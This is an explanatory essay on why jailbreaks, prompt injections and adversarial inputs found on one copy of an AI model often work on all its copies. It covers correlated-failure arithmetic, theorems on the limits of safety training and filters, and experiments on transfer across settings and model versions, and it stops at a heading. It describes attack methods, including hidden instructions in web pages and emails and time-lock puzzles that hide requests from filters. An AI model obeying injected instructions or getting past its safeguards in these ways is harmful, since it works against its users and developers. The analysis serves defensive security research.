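# Why one exploit can work against every deployed copy of an AI model

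## What it means for an exploit to work on every copy

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training fixes the weights, which determine how the model responds to an input. A developer trains a model once and then runs the same weights many times, for many users at once. Each running use is a copy, or instance, of the model. An exploit is an input or technique that reliably makes a model do what its developer or user meant to prevent. Because the copies share their weights, an exploit found on one copy can usually be reused on the others. People seem to be different, since a lie that fools one bank clerk may fail on the next, and the liar has to reach each clerk separately.

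### What copies share

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, notes that starting another copy of a model is much easier than educating another expert. It adds that the outputs of copies running in parallel are not necessarily independent.

In other respects, copies have little to do with each other. Windows on Theory's blog essay *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that instances have separate contexts (the text a model processes during a run) and no common memory, and that many exist only for one short subtask. A developer can add memory, for instance by saving notes about a user and inserting them into later conversations, but these notes are only more input and don't change the weights. Tricking one copy therefore changes nothing in the others. A defrauded clerk might warn the rest of the office,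 but with a model, the developer has to notice the trick and then change something in every copy.

Sharing weights is a stricter condition than sharing a training recipe. Two training runs that follow the same recipe can end in different weights, which makes the results different models even if they look similar to a user. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that such models do not all fail on the same attacks.

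### Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the model's own user tries to get output that the developer blocks. Suppose a company's homework tutor should give only hints, but a pupil gets the finished answer by claiming to be the teacher. False claims like this are common enough that Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, warns about them.

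An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. For example, someone could change a photograph of a cat in ways that nobody would notice, and photo-sorting software would then file it under dogs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists more serious cases in which altered images have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

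In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a cookery blog might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI assistant to end its summary with a fact about penguins. A user who asked only for a summary of the recipe would then get the fact about penguins too.

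Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these attacks under slightly different names: evasion attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. The difference that matters for the question of copies is who attacks whom. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but usually a victim in a prompt injection. The victim of an adversarial input is whoever relies on the model's judgement, such as the passengers of a car.

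### Three meanings of "universal"

Writers on AI security use the word "universal" for three different properties, and an exploit can have any one of them without the others.

"Universal" most commonly describes the range of blocked requests that a jailbreak unlocks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in one domain and yields detailed, specific harmful information. Breadth matters to them because a non-expert carrying out a complex scientific process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that works for a single question is of little use. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attack testing at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly contrasts a reusable recipe with a single case of a model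 producing something toxic. Neither definition refers to the number of copies, and a trick that unlocks only one answer may still work on every copy.

Replication means that an exploit found on one copy of a model also works on another copy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, imagine a seller who supplies one image classifier to many buyers, perhaps inside self-driving cars. A malicious buyer wants to fool another buyer's car. Finding a working adversarial input may take around 10,000 probes, which nobody can run on a stranger's car, so the attacker searches on his own car and then alters a road sign that the victim will pass. Finding the first working exploit takes money, time or expertise, but it doesn't require access to the victim's car. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the seller has given everyone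 identical copies, an adversarial input found on any copy always works on every other.

If a classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, an image that fools it once will, almost by definition, always fool it. A sign that fools one car may not fool another, though, because the camera receives a different image at dusk or from another lane. More can vary for a language model with instructions, tools and filters around it.

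An exploit that also works on a model with different weights is said to transfer. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses "universal" in this sense, for failures that occurred in all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Of the 625 kinds of behaviour it mapped, 28 qualified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that such overlaps may occur because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Shared weights guarantee much more similarity, so evidence about transfer probably understates replication, and neither is a valid measure of the other.

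### What can differ between copies with the same weights

A copy's response depends on its weights and on every other input to the run. Two copies of one model can differ in all of the following ways.

| What differs | Example | Effect on an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions from the business that deploys the model | A hospital tool and a shop's helpdesk | Can make the same request look legitimate or suspicious |
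| Tools and permissions | One copy only writes text, another can send email | Changes what a successful exploit can do |
| Conversation so far | A fresh chat and one with fifty earlier messages | Changes the input, and so possibly the outcome |
| Stored memory | Saved notes about one user | Changes the input in a way an outsider may not know |
| Sampling randomness | The same question asked twice | Makes the result vary from one attempt to the next |
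| Safeguard classifiers: separate models that screen inputs or outputs | A filter on one service and none on another | Gives the attacker a further model to defeat |
| Model version | An app that still runs last year's release | Means different weights, so the question becomes one of transfer |

Whether an exploit works can depend on the system prompt. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for medical information that could be risky in the wrong hands. Claude should be more willing to answer if the deploying business has said that Claude is assisting intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the business has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable. If the model behaves as intended, a false claim to be a nurse could succeed in the first deployment and fail in the second, even though the weights are identical.

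A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities, so an exploit can work on one attempt and fail on another. Its success rate should be about the same on every copy with the same set-up. If it works one time in five on the copy where someone found it, it should work about one time in five on the others. A single failed attempt is therefore little evidence that a copy is safe, and it only delays an attacker who can retry.

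Classifiers protect a copy of a model only to the extent that they are hard to defeat. Sharma and colleagues describe one classifier that screens inputs and another that scores the output as it appears and can stop it partway. An exploit then has to beat both the model and the classifiers. But if the developer puts the same classifiers around every copy, an exploit that beats this combination once should work on other copies too. Variation between copies helps most when an attacker cannot predict it, but standard products tend to have predictable settings.

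### Two ways the harm multiplies

How much the harm from an exploit grows with the number of copies it would work on depends on the kind of exploit. One that would work on a million copies does not necessarily do a million times the harm.

The effect of a jailbreak grows with the number of people who learn it and want to use it. The pupil who fools the homework tutor affects only his own session, and his classmates' copies behave as before until he tells them how he did it. One person can open many sessions, but whether that adds much harm depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a dangerous answer gains little from getting it twice, while a fraudster who wants ten thousand personalised messages gains from each one.

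Anthropic's guidance for Claude suggests that it imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Under this guidance, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. A jailbreak that spreads changes Claude's policy, without the developer's approval, for everyone who knows the trick.

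The more copies of a model encounter a prompt injection or adversarial input, the more copies it can affect. Those copies are working for other people, and the attacker doesn't need to recruit anyone or even know who the victims are. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 assistants read a planted web page and the injection works one time in a hundred, it redirects about 1,000 of them. The harm depends on what each copy can do. A copy that can only summarise text will produce a bad summary, while one with access to a mailbox could send the emails to someone else.

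Heavy reliance on a few models looks most worrying in this second case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly says that a common weakness may affect many applications, but adds that local safeguards and conditions shape the consequences. That qualification seems right, and it means that an exploit that works on every copy can be catastrophic in one deployment and only a nuisance in another.

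### An early statement: Scharre on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one, raised this concern before chatbots did. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) argued that a software flaw in one such weapon is likely to be present in all identical ones, so if one can be hacked, the others probably can be too. He concluded that a military should consider the total damage that every weapon of that type in operation could do before someone stops them, not just the damage from one. The outcome he feared most was mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

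Scharre listed several ways an enemy might bring this about. Besides ordinary hacking and spoofing (sending false data), he named "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting in a certain way. The attacker needs no access to the software, only a good idea of how it will react. Prompt injection fits this description fairly well. Scharre's civilian example was the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, after which US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market with trading algorithms. Because investigators still disagreed about the causes, he said only that behavioural hacking may have contributed.

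He thought common sense gave people some natural resistance to hacking. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as a clumsy enemy ruse, and one who receives the coordinates of his own base as a target can treat them as an error. The autonomous systems of the time could not depart from their instructions in this way.

Scharre also argues from differences between people, but in another part of the report, where he discusses mistakes and mass failures. He writes that humans are idiosyncratic and that thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way. He does not apply this to deception, and doing so would take a further step, because independent mistakes tend to vary, while a deceiver can choose a lie that many people are disposed to believe. Common sense protects against absurd orders,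 but not against the plausible ones a competent liar gives.

In Scharre's main case study, people both contributed to the failure and helped contain it. In March 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado after its software mistook the aircraft for a missile. A human operator had to approve the shot and did. An Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", which suggests that training can give many people the same weakness. But people also regained control after each of the two friendly-fire shootings that spring, and Scharre credits them with keeping isolated accidents from growing into mass fratricide.

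His point about common sense has held up less well than his point about identical systems. Developers now try to train models to weigh context and refuse suspicious requests, which is much of what Anthropic's medical example is about. When a model learns to reject absurd orders, every copy gains that ability, along with any gaps that remain in it.

### The claims at issue

The modern argument joins Scharre's observations into a chain of three claims. One is that an exploit that works on one copy works on the others, despite different system prompts, tools and filters. Experiments and incidents can test this directly. Another is that people do not fail in this way, because deceiving one person does not make it comparably easy to deceive the next thousand. Mass fraud and propaganda are reasons to doubt this claim, at least in its strong form.

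The last claim is that a widely copied model needs to be more robust than a person in the same job, because a chance of failure that would be tolerable in one worker is, for the model, a chance that every copy fails together. This does not follow from the other two claims alone, because a developer might accept a model that someone will eventually break if the developer can repair every copy within hours, make the copies differ, or restrict what each copy may do.

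## The theory of shared failure

A population of identical copies need not fail more often on average than a population of varied agents. But the copies fail together, which makes the worst case much worse and gives an attacker a reason to search for a flaw. Most of the argument requires only elementary probability.

### Why a flaw belongs to the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that turns the prompt and the output so far into probabilities for the next fragment of text. The only randomness comes from the software that draws a fragment from those probabilities, so an exploit has the same success rate on every copy that receives the same input.

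*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly more general result. If two networks return the same output for every input, any change to the input that harms one harms the other to exactly the same degree, even if their internal representations (the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its output) differ. The proof is close to a tautology, because the outputs never differ, but it makes clear that the guarantee covers only copies that receive the same whole input, including the system prompt.

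### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance of falling for a trick. If the chances are independent, as they might be for people who differ and don't talk to each other, 1,000 agents fall for it on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically differs from that average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. The chance that more than 1,200 fall for it is less than one in a billion.

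Now suppose that the agents are copies of one model, and that one trick in a hundred always works on this model while the rest never do. A randomly chosen trick then has a 99% chance of fooling no agents and a 1% chance of fooling all 100,000. The average number fooled is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9,950. Someone who tested many tricks on a single agent would record a 1% failure rate in both cases and could not tell the two cases apart.

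In *Class Breaks*, an essay on flaws that defeat a whole class of computer systems at once, Schneier (2016) compares isolated and shared failures to different insurance risks. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood or an earthquake strikes all of them or none. Insurers can handle both, he writes, but the risks are inherently different.

If harms simply add up, shared failures and the same number of independent ones are equally bad on average. Shared failures are worse when failures do more damage all at once than spread over time. A hospital can probably work around one misdirected assistant by asking another, but not if every assistant is following the same false instruction.

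### An attacker who can search

Schneier points out that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defences and look for a flaw they can use repeatedly. With such an attacker, the averages are no longer equal. If he tries 500 different tricks on one copy, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. He therefore has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and it will then work on all 100,000 copies. If he instead tries one trick on each of 500 different people, he deceives about five of them.

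He would need about 100 tries per person to deceive all 100,000 people, or ten million in total, even if nobody grew suspicious. Against the copies, he needs about 100 tries on average to find an exploit, and then one more for each copy he wants to attack. More copies increase what he can gain without increasing the number of tries needed to find the exploit, although whether the search is worthwhile also depends on how much he values each success.

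Schneier uses the example of door locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if its lock has the same design. An attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a key card that opens every room, and if he publishes his software, people with no skill can do it too.

The 99.3% figure depends on the tricks being independent, and real ones often aren't. If the 500 tricks are variations on 50 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works drops to about 39%. An attacker therefore benefits more from new ideas than from rewordings of an old one.

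Fixing the exploit an attacker found may not help for long. If 1% of possible tricks work and the developer blocks one of them, nearly 1% still work, and the next search takes about as much effort as the last. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that language models are roughly in this position. Even bloggers have the resources to maintain working jailbreaks, they write, while defences take substantial effort and generalise poorly to other attacks. A fix that blocked a whole family of tricks would make the next search harder, which is why they want developers to design models for security from the beginning.

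### Retrying on a copy that does not remember

If an exploit works 20% of the time, the chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98.8%.

The tries are independent only if each one starts from the same state. An attacker can usually arrange this with a language model by opening a new conversation, which contains nothing from the failed attempt. The attacker cannot reset a bank clerk who has just refused a suspicious call, because she remembers the voice and the story. Her chance of giving in to a second call may fall to almost nothing, or it may rise if persistence wears her down.

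Within a single conversation, a model has something like a memory, because its earlier replies are part of its input. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) model this effect mathematically in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. In their model, an early refusal makes later refusals more likely, so an attacker needs more text to overcome them than in a single prompt. The attacker can remove that obstacle by starting a new conversation.

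A developer can make up for the model's lack of memory with outside controls, for instance by suspending an account after a series of suspicious requests. This doesn't help with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, because an attacker can run it on his own computer and practise attacks unmonitored.

Defenders can also use repeated sampling. If the software draws five answers and releases only the best-behaved one, an exploit that works on 20% of answers succeeds only when all five are bad, which happens 0.032% of the time. Wolf and colleagues show that an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt, and that the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

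### Partial correlation and the loss of redundancy

Organisations often ask a second person to check the first person's work. If two checkers are independent and a trick fools each of them 1% of the time, it fools both 0.01% of the time. If the second checker is a copy of the first and reads the same material, the trick can fool both 1% of the time, and in that case the second check adds nothing.

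*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this idea to software security. Developers now use generative models to write programs, defend them and attack them in tests. Each stage can catch the others' mistakes only to the extent that the stages fail independently, which is unlikely when the same model runs all three.

Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and identity. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two agents' failures on the same trick, so that ρ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail or hold out together. If a trick fools each of two checkers with probability p, it fools both with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Among N such agents, the standard deviation of the number that fall is √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). For p = 1% and N = 100,000, the formulas give these values:

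| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the number that fall | Chance that both of two checkers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 995 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 3,147 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 7,036 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9,950 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.01 between failures makes little difference to two checkers, but it multiplies the standard deviation of the number of failures among 100,000 agents by about 32. In a large population, even a slight tendency to fail together matters more than all the individual variation. This applies to people too, so assuming that they fail independently probably makes them look more reliable than they are.

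Failures across copies of one model can have a correlation below 1, because each copy draws its own random sample. If every trick worked on the model 1% of the time, 100,000 copies would behave like 100,000 independent people, with about 1,000 falling for each trick. If instead one trick in twenty works 20% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but the correlation is about 0.19. A working trick would then defeat about 20,000 copies at the first attempt, and nearly all of them if the attacker could retry 20 times on each. Shared weights are dangerous because some tricks work far better than others, and an attacker can use his own copy to find out which ones.

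Engineers encountered correlated failure long before language models existed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-launch decision program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures were due to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so programs written for the same task can apparently contain the same mistakes even when different programmers or agents write them.

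Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed almost all of them, since the predicted 115 joint failures among 48 programs imply less than one for an average group of three. In a larger comparison by Nogueira and colleagues, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who would look for the inputs on which the programs fail together.

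Other measurements of correlation are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some correlation is inevitable, because an event that surprises everybody makes even unrelated forecasters err in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear depending on how the analyst expects independent models to behave and which models and questions are included. These figures cannot be used as ρ in a calculation about attacks, but they suggest that using several suppliers does not guarantee independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from studies in which models from different providers chose identical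 wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### Why separately trained models share flaws

Models with different weights may make the same errors because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a gap in the training data from errors caused by random choices during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can correct the second kind but not the first. If several banks train their lending models on one dataset that happens to contain nobody from a small group of creditworthy people, every bank may reject the same qualified applicant from that group.

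If each bank had its own independent dataset, and each model had a probability q of wrongly rejecting this applicant, all t models would do so with probability qᵗ. For q = 10% and three banks, that is 0.1%. With a single shared dataset, the probability can stay near 10% however many models the banks train. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to a small value γ requires the dataset to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ), whatever the training method. Their theory concerns a fixed applicant. An attacker who searches for inputs that every model gets wrong would presumably cause joint failure more often.

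Models may also share flaws because of patterns in their training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers learn any pattern that helps them predict the right label, including faint patterns that people cannot see. A tiny change to an image can reverse these "non-robust features". Two models trained on similar images are likely to learn many of the same features, so an alteration that fools one model will often fool the other.

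To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a standard classifier mistook each one for something else, then labelled each photograph with the mistaken class. The new training set looked completely mislabelled to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This is strong evidence that such features exist and that models use them, but it doesn't show that they explain every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed some that don't depend on them.

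A geometrical argument in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two accurate classifiers must have adversarial inputs in common if the data follow a particular mathematical model. If the classifiers disagree on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, the guarantee that a small alteration fools both is only two percentage points weaker than the guarantee for one. Where the assumption about the data holds, it seems developers cannot make classifiers both very accurate and very different from each other.

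*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in how a network stores concepts. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and an input that changes one also disturbs others. In small artificial examples, models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that, across 20 open-weight language models, jailbreaks transferred more readily between models with similar internal representations. This correlation fits the overlap explanation but doesn't establish it as the mechanism.

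Transfer isn't inevitable, however. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes images of handwritten 3s and 7s with a pattern added to two central pixels. The pattern indicates which digit is shown, but only sufficiently complex models can use it. A simple model and a more complex one can therefore come to rely on different features of the same images, which makes them less likely to share flaws.

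According to Gupta and colleagues, attacks that alter a network's internal representation directly, instead of its input, should rarely transfer to other networks. Such an attack has the same effect on a second network only if the two representations line up. For example, if the second representation is a random rotation of the first in 4,096 dimensions, their formula implies that the attack keeps about 1% of its strength on average, and half the time it acts in the wrong direction. They suggest this is why earlier researchers could not transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both pictures and text, since such models treat a picture more like a change to their representations than like ordinary input. Copies of one model have identical representations, so even these attacks transfer between them.

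### Can training remove every exploit?

Wolf and colleagues offer the best-known argument that training cannot protect a model against every prompt if it makes an undesired behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has a small weight, α, before the user types anything. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, so text that the ill-behaved component is more likely to produce than the well-behaved one raises the ill-behaved component's weight. If each sentence of such text raises the logarithm of the odds by at least a positive amount β on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. A long enough prompt will therefore make the ill-behaved component dominate, however small α is, provided it is above zero.

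Their main theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4), where α is the initial weight of the ill-behaved component and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that component's. From experiments with Meta's Llama models, they estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, the initial weight is about two in a billion, and a prompt of about three sentences is enough for ε = 0.01. Making the behaviour another thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence. A protective system prompt also lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length.

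The theorem assumes more than that α is above zero, which is easy to accept because nearly every language model gives some positive probability to any text. It also assumes that the rare bad outputs form a coherent component that stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the prompt becomes. This is harder to accept. The theorem further assumes fixed weights and no outside filter.

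Wolf and colleagues could not extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they fine-tuned another model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Prompts drawn from this stand-in made a Llama 2 chat model behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, which they scored one sentence at a time. A disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than correct answers to a long series of dangerous technical questions, so the experiment supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about universal jailbreaks.

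They also conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. They estimated that β was about five times higher in a model after such training than before it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a more recent paper with a similar title, studies a different limit, so it does not answer Wolf and colleagues. It calculates how much a developer can improve a model's score on a measure of good behaviour for a given amount of change to the original model, and finds that choosing the best of several answers comes close to the optimum. A model could reach that optimum and still have exploits.

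### Can a filter catch every exploit?

If training leaves exploits in place, a developer can try to filter out the prompts that use them. Ball and colleagues prove that this cannot always work when the filter is significantly faster than the model. They show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, someone could construct a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

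The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for quickly locking a message so that opening it takes at least a certain amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful request inside text that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter doesn't. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights. Ball and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the filter is weaker than the model, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

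A similar result holds for output filters, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. However, the proof uses a specially constructed standard of harm as well as a specially constructed model. Under that standard, an answer is harmful because it contains a hidden message that no efficient filter can find. It is hard to say how closely this resembles any harm a developer would want to block.

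Wolf and colleagues' theorems apply to every model that meets their conditions, while Ball and colleagues' show only that some models defeat every fast filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to trust any filter completely. But their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than their theorems, which don't rule out a filter that stops nearly every attack people actually find and makes the rest much harder to carry out.

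### What theory cannot settle

All of these calculations depend on the chance that a new trick works, which can't be derived from the arithmetic or the theorems. The 1% in the examples is invented. If the true chance were one in a million, an attacker would have only a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 500 tries and would need nearly 700,000 tries for an even chance.

Software engineers can roughly estimate how many flaws a program contains. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code in an average professional program, and 0.01 per thousand in a NASA application on which the agency spends about $30 million a year. A model's weights have no lines of code to inspect, and a flaw in them may go unnoticed until someone finds an input that triggers it.

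Theory also cannot predict how much money or time each attempt will take. An attacker who can generate and test tricks automatically for a fraction of a cent each might make 700,000 attempts for a few thousand dollars. If each attempt takes an expert an hour, the same number would take several hundred working years.

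## Experiments on replication and transfer

Copies of one model often run with different system prompts, tools and tasks. Researchers have measured how well exploits transfer across these differences, and to models with different weights. The success rate usually drops as the target becomes less like the original, but the size of the drop varies greatly. It is much smaller when attackers can rework the exploit than when they reuse the exact text.

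### The same weights in a different setting

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attacks on one model in two settings. The attacks were emails that contestants had written to make an AI assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The contestants did not know the assistant's system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. When the researchers replayed the emails to GPT-4o in the same kind of assistant, 58% succeeded. They then gave GPT-4o a new system prompt and a different job, analysing a data file that contained the emails, and 37% succeeded.

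The emails therefore kept about two-thirds of their success rate, although nobody had adapted them. This was a fairly easy transfer, though, because the second agent also had a tool for sending email, which the attacks required. The two averages also don't show whether the same emails succeeded in both settings.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested a larger transfer in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Their simulated agents handled office files and email, bank transactions, team messages or travel bookings. They used an automated search to look for injections that would work across 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, none involving travel. They then tested the resulting injections on 80 combinations, 20 of which involved travel. They ran the search four times against each model and tried every injection six times per combination.

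On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the injections succeeded 45.2% of the time overall and did almost as well in travel as elsewhere. On GPT-5, they succeeded 4.7% of the time overall and kept working on new combinations in the familiar areas, but they never worked in travel. At the overall rate, the 480 travel trials would have produced about 22 successes, so the zero is probably not due to chance, although the trials repeat four injections and so are not independent.

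The two models were also vulnerable to different kinds of injection. Qwen3-4B followed generic commands unrelated to the user's task, so changing the task made little difference. GPT-5 mostly did not follow such commands, and the injections that worked on it had to fit the user's request. Making a model more robust may therefore also make its remaining exploits replicate less well across settings, but two models are too few to establish this.

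A single model's vulnerability can also vary widely with the setting. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that read instructions from a screen, Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempted the attacker's task in under 6% of cases on Amazon and under 2% on the BBC's site, but often in more than 40% on messaging and email platforms. The users' tasks also differed between platforms, so the setting alone may not explain the gap.

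The claim that an exploit works on every copy is therefore nearly accurate when the copies have the same set-up, as they do for many users of a standard chatbot. For agents that different businesses build on the same model, the claim is more of an upper limit. Exploits in these tests lost anywhere from almost none to all of their effectiveness.

Tests that replay a fixed text can also make attackers look weaker than they are. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) planted existing injections in 1,024 web tasks and tested seven browsing agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task and revise the injection each time, it succeeded on 31% (against Claude Sonnet 5) to 95% of tasks. A task counted as a success if any attempt worked, so part of the increase may come from retrying rather than revising. Even so, an attacker can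 use an injection that fails in a new setting as a starting point.

### Later versions of a model

Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* how many jailbreaks from one catalogue worked on three Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The catalogue belongs to 0DIN, a business that rewards researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems and tests every new model against the jailbreaks it already knows.

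The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model, which cut the test short. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or explain what counted as working, so the figures are not success rates. 0DIN markets a scanner for this kind of testing, which gives it an interest in finding flaws. But the drop from 130 to 91 does not depend on the interrupted test. If 0DIN retried all 130 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, at least 39 had stopped working, and up to 91 may have survived the update.

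Abdelnabi and colleagues report success rates for another developer's models. Contestants had written their emails to fool GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, a small open-weight model. The same emails later succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, neither of which existed during the contest. Earlier tests, which used smaller sets of standard attacks, had found a success rate of at most 0.2% on GPT-5. A low success rate for standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new version has lost its predecessors' flaws.

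Newer versions are sometimes less robust. In *VPI-Bench*, injections on Amazon succeeded in 4.4% of cases against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 31.7% against its successor, Sonnet 3.7. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal with jailbreaks. He had an attacker model rewrite 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. The two methods he used on every model succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

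The models' weak points hardly overlapped. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on technical requests, such as developing software exploits, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. An update may therefore remove some flaws and introduce others. But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its poor result. He also generated new attacks for each model, so his rates do not measure how many jailbreaks transferred from one version to the next. His results are compatible with 0DIN's falling counts, because old jailbreaks can stop working while new ones remain easy to find.

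Businesses also create their own versions of open-weight models by fine-tuning them, or training them a little further. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of a Llama 2 chat model to predict which jailbreaks would also work on a fine-tuned version. About 75% of the predictions were correct, even for a version not used to build the predictor. How good that is depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred. But it suggests that an attacker who has the original weights could pick out promising jailbreaks for a private version without ever seeing it.

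### Models from other developers

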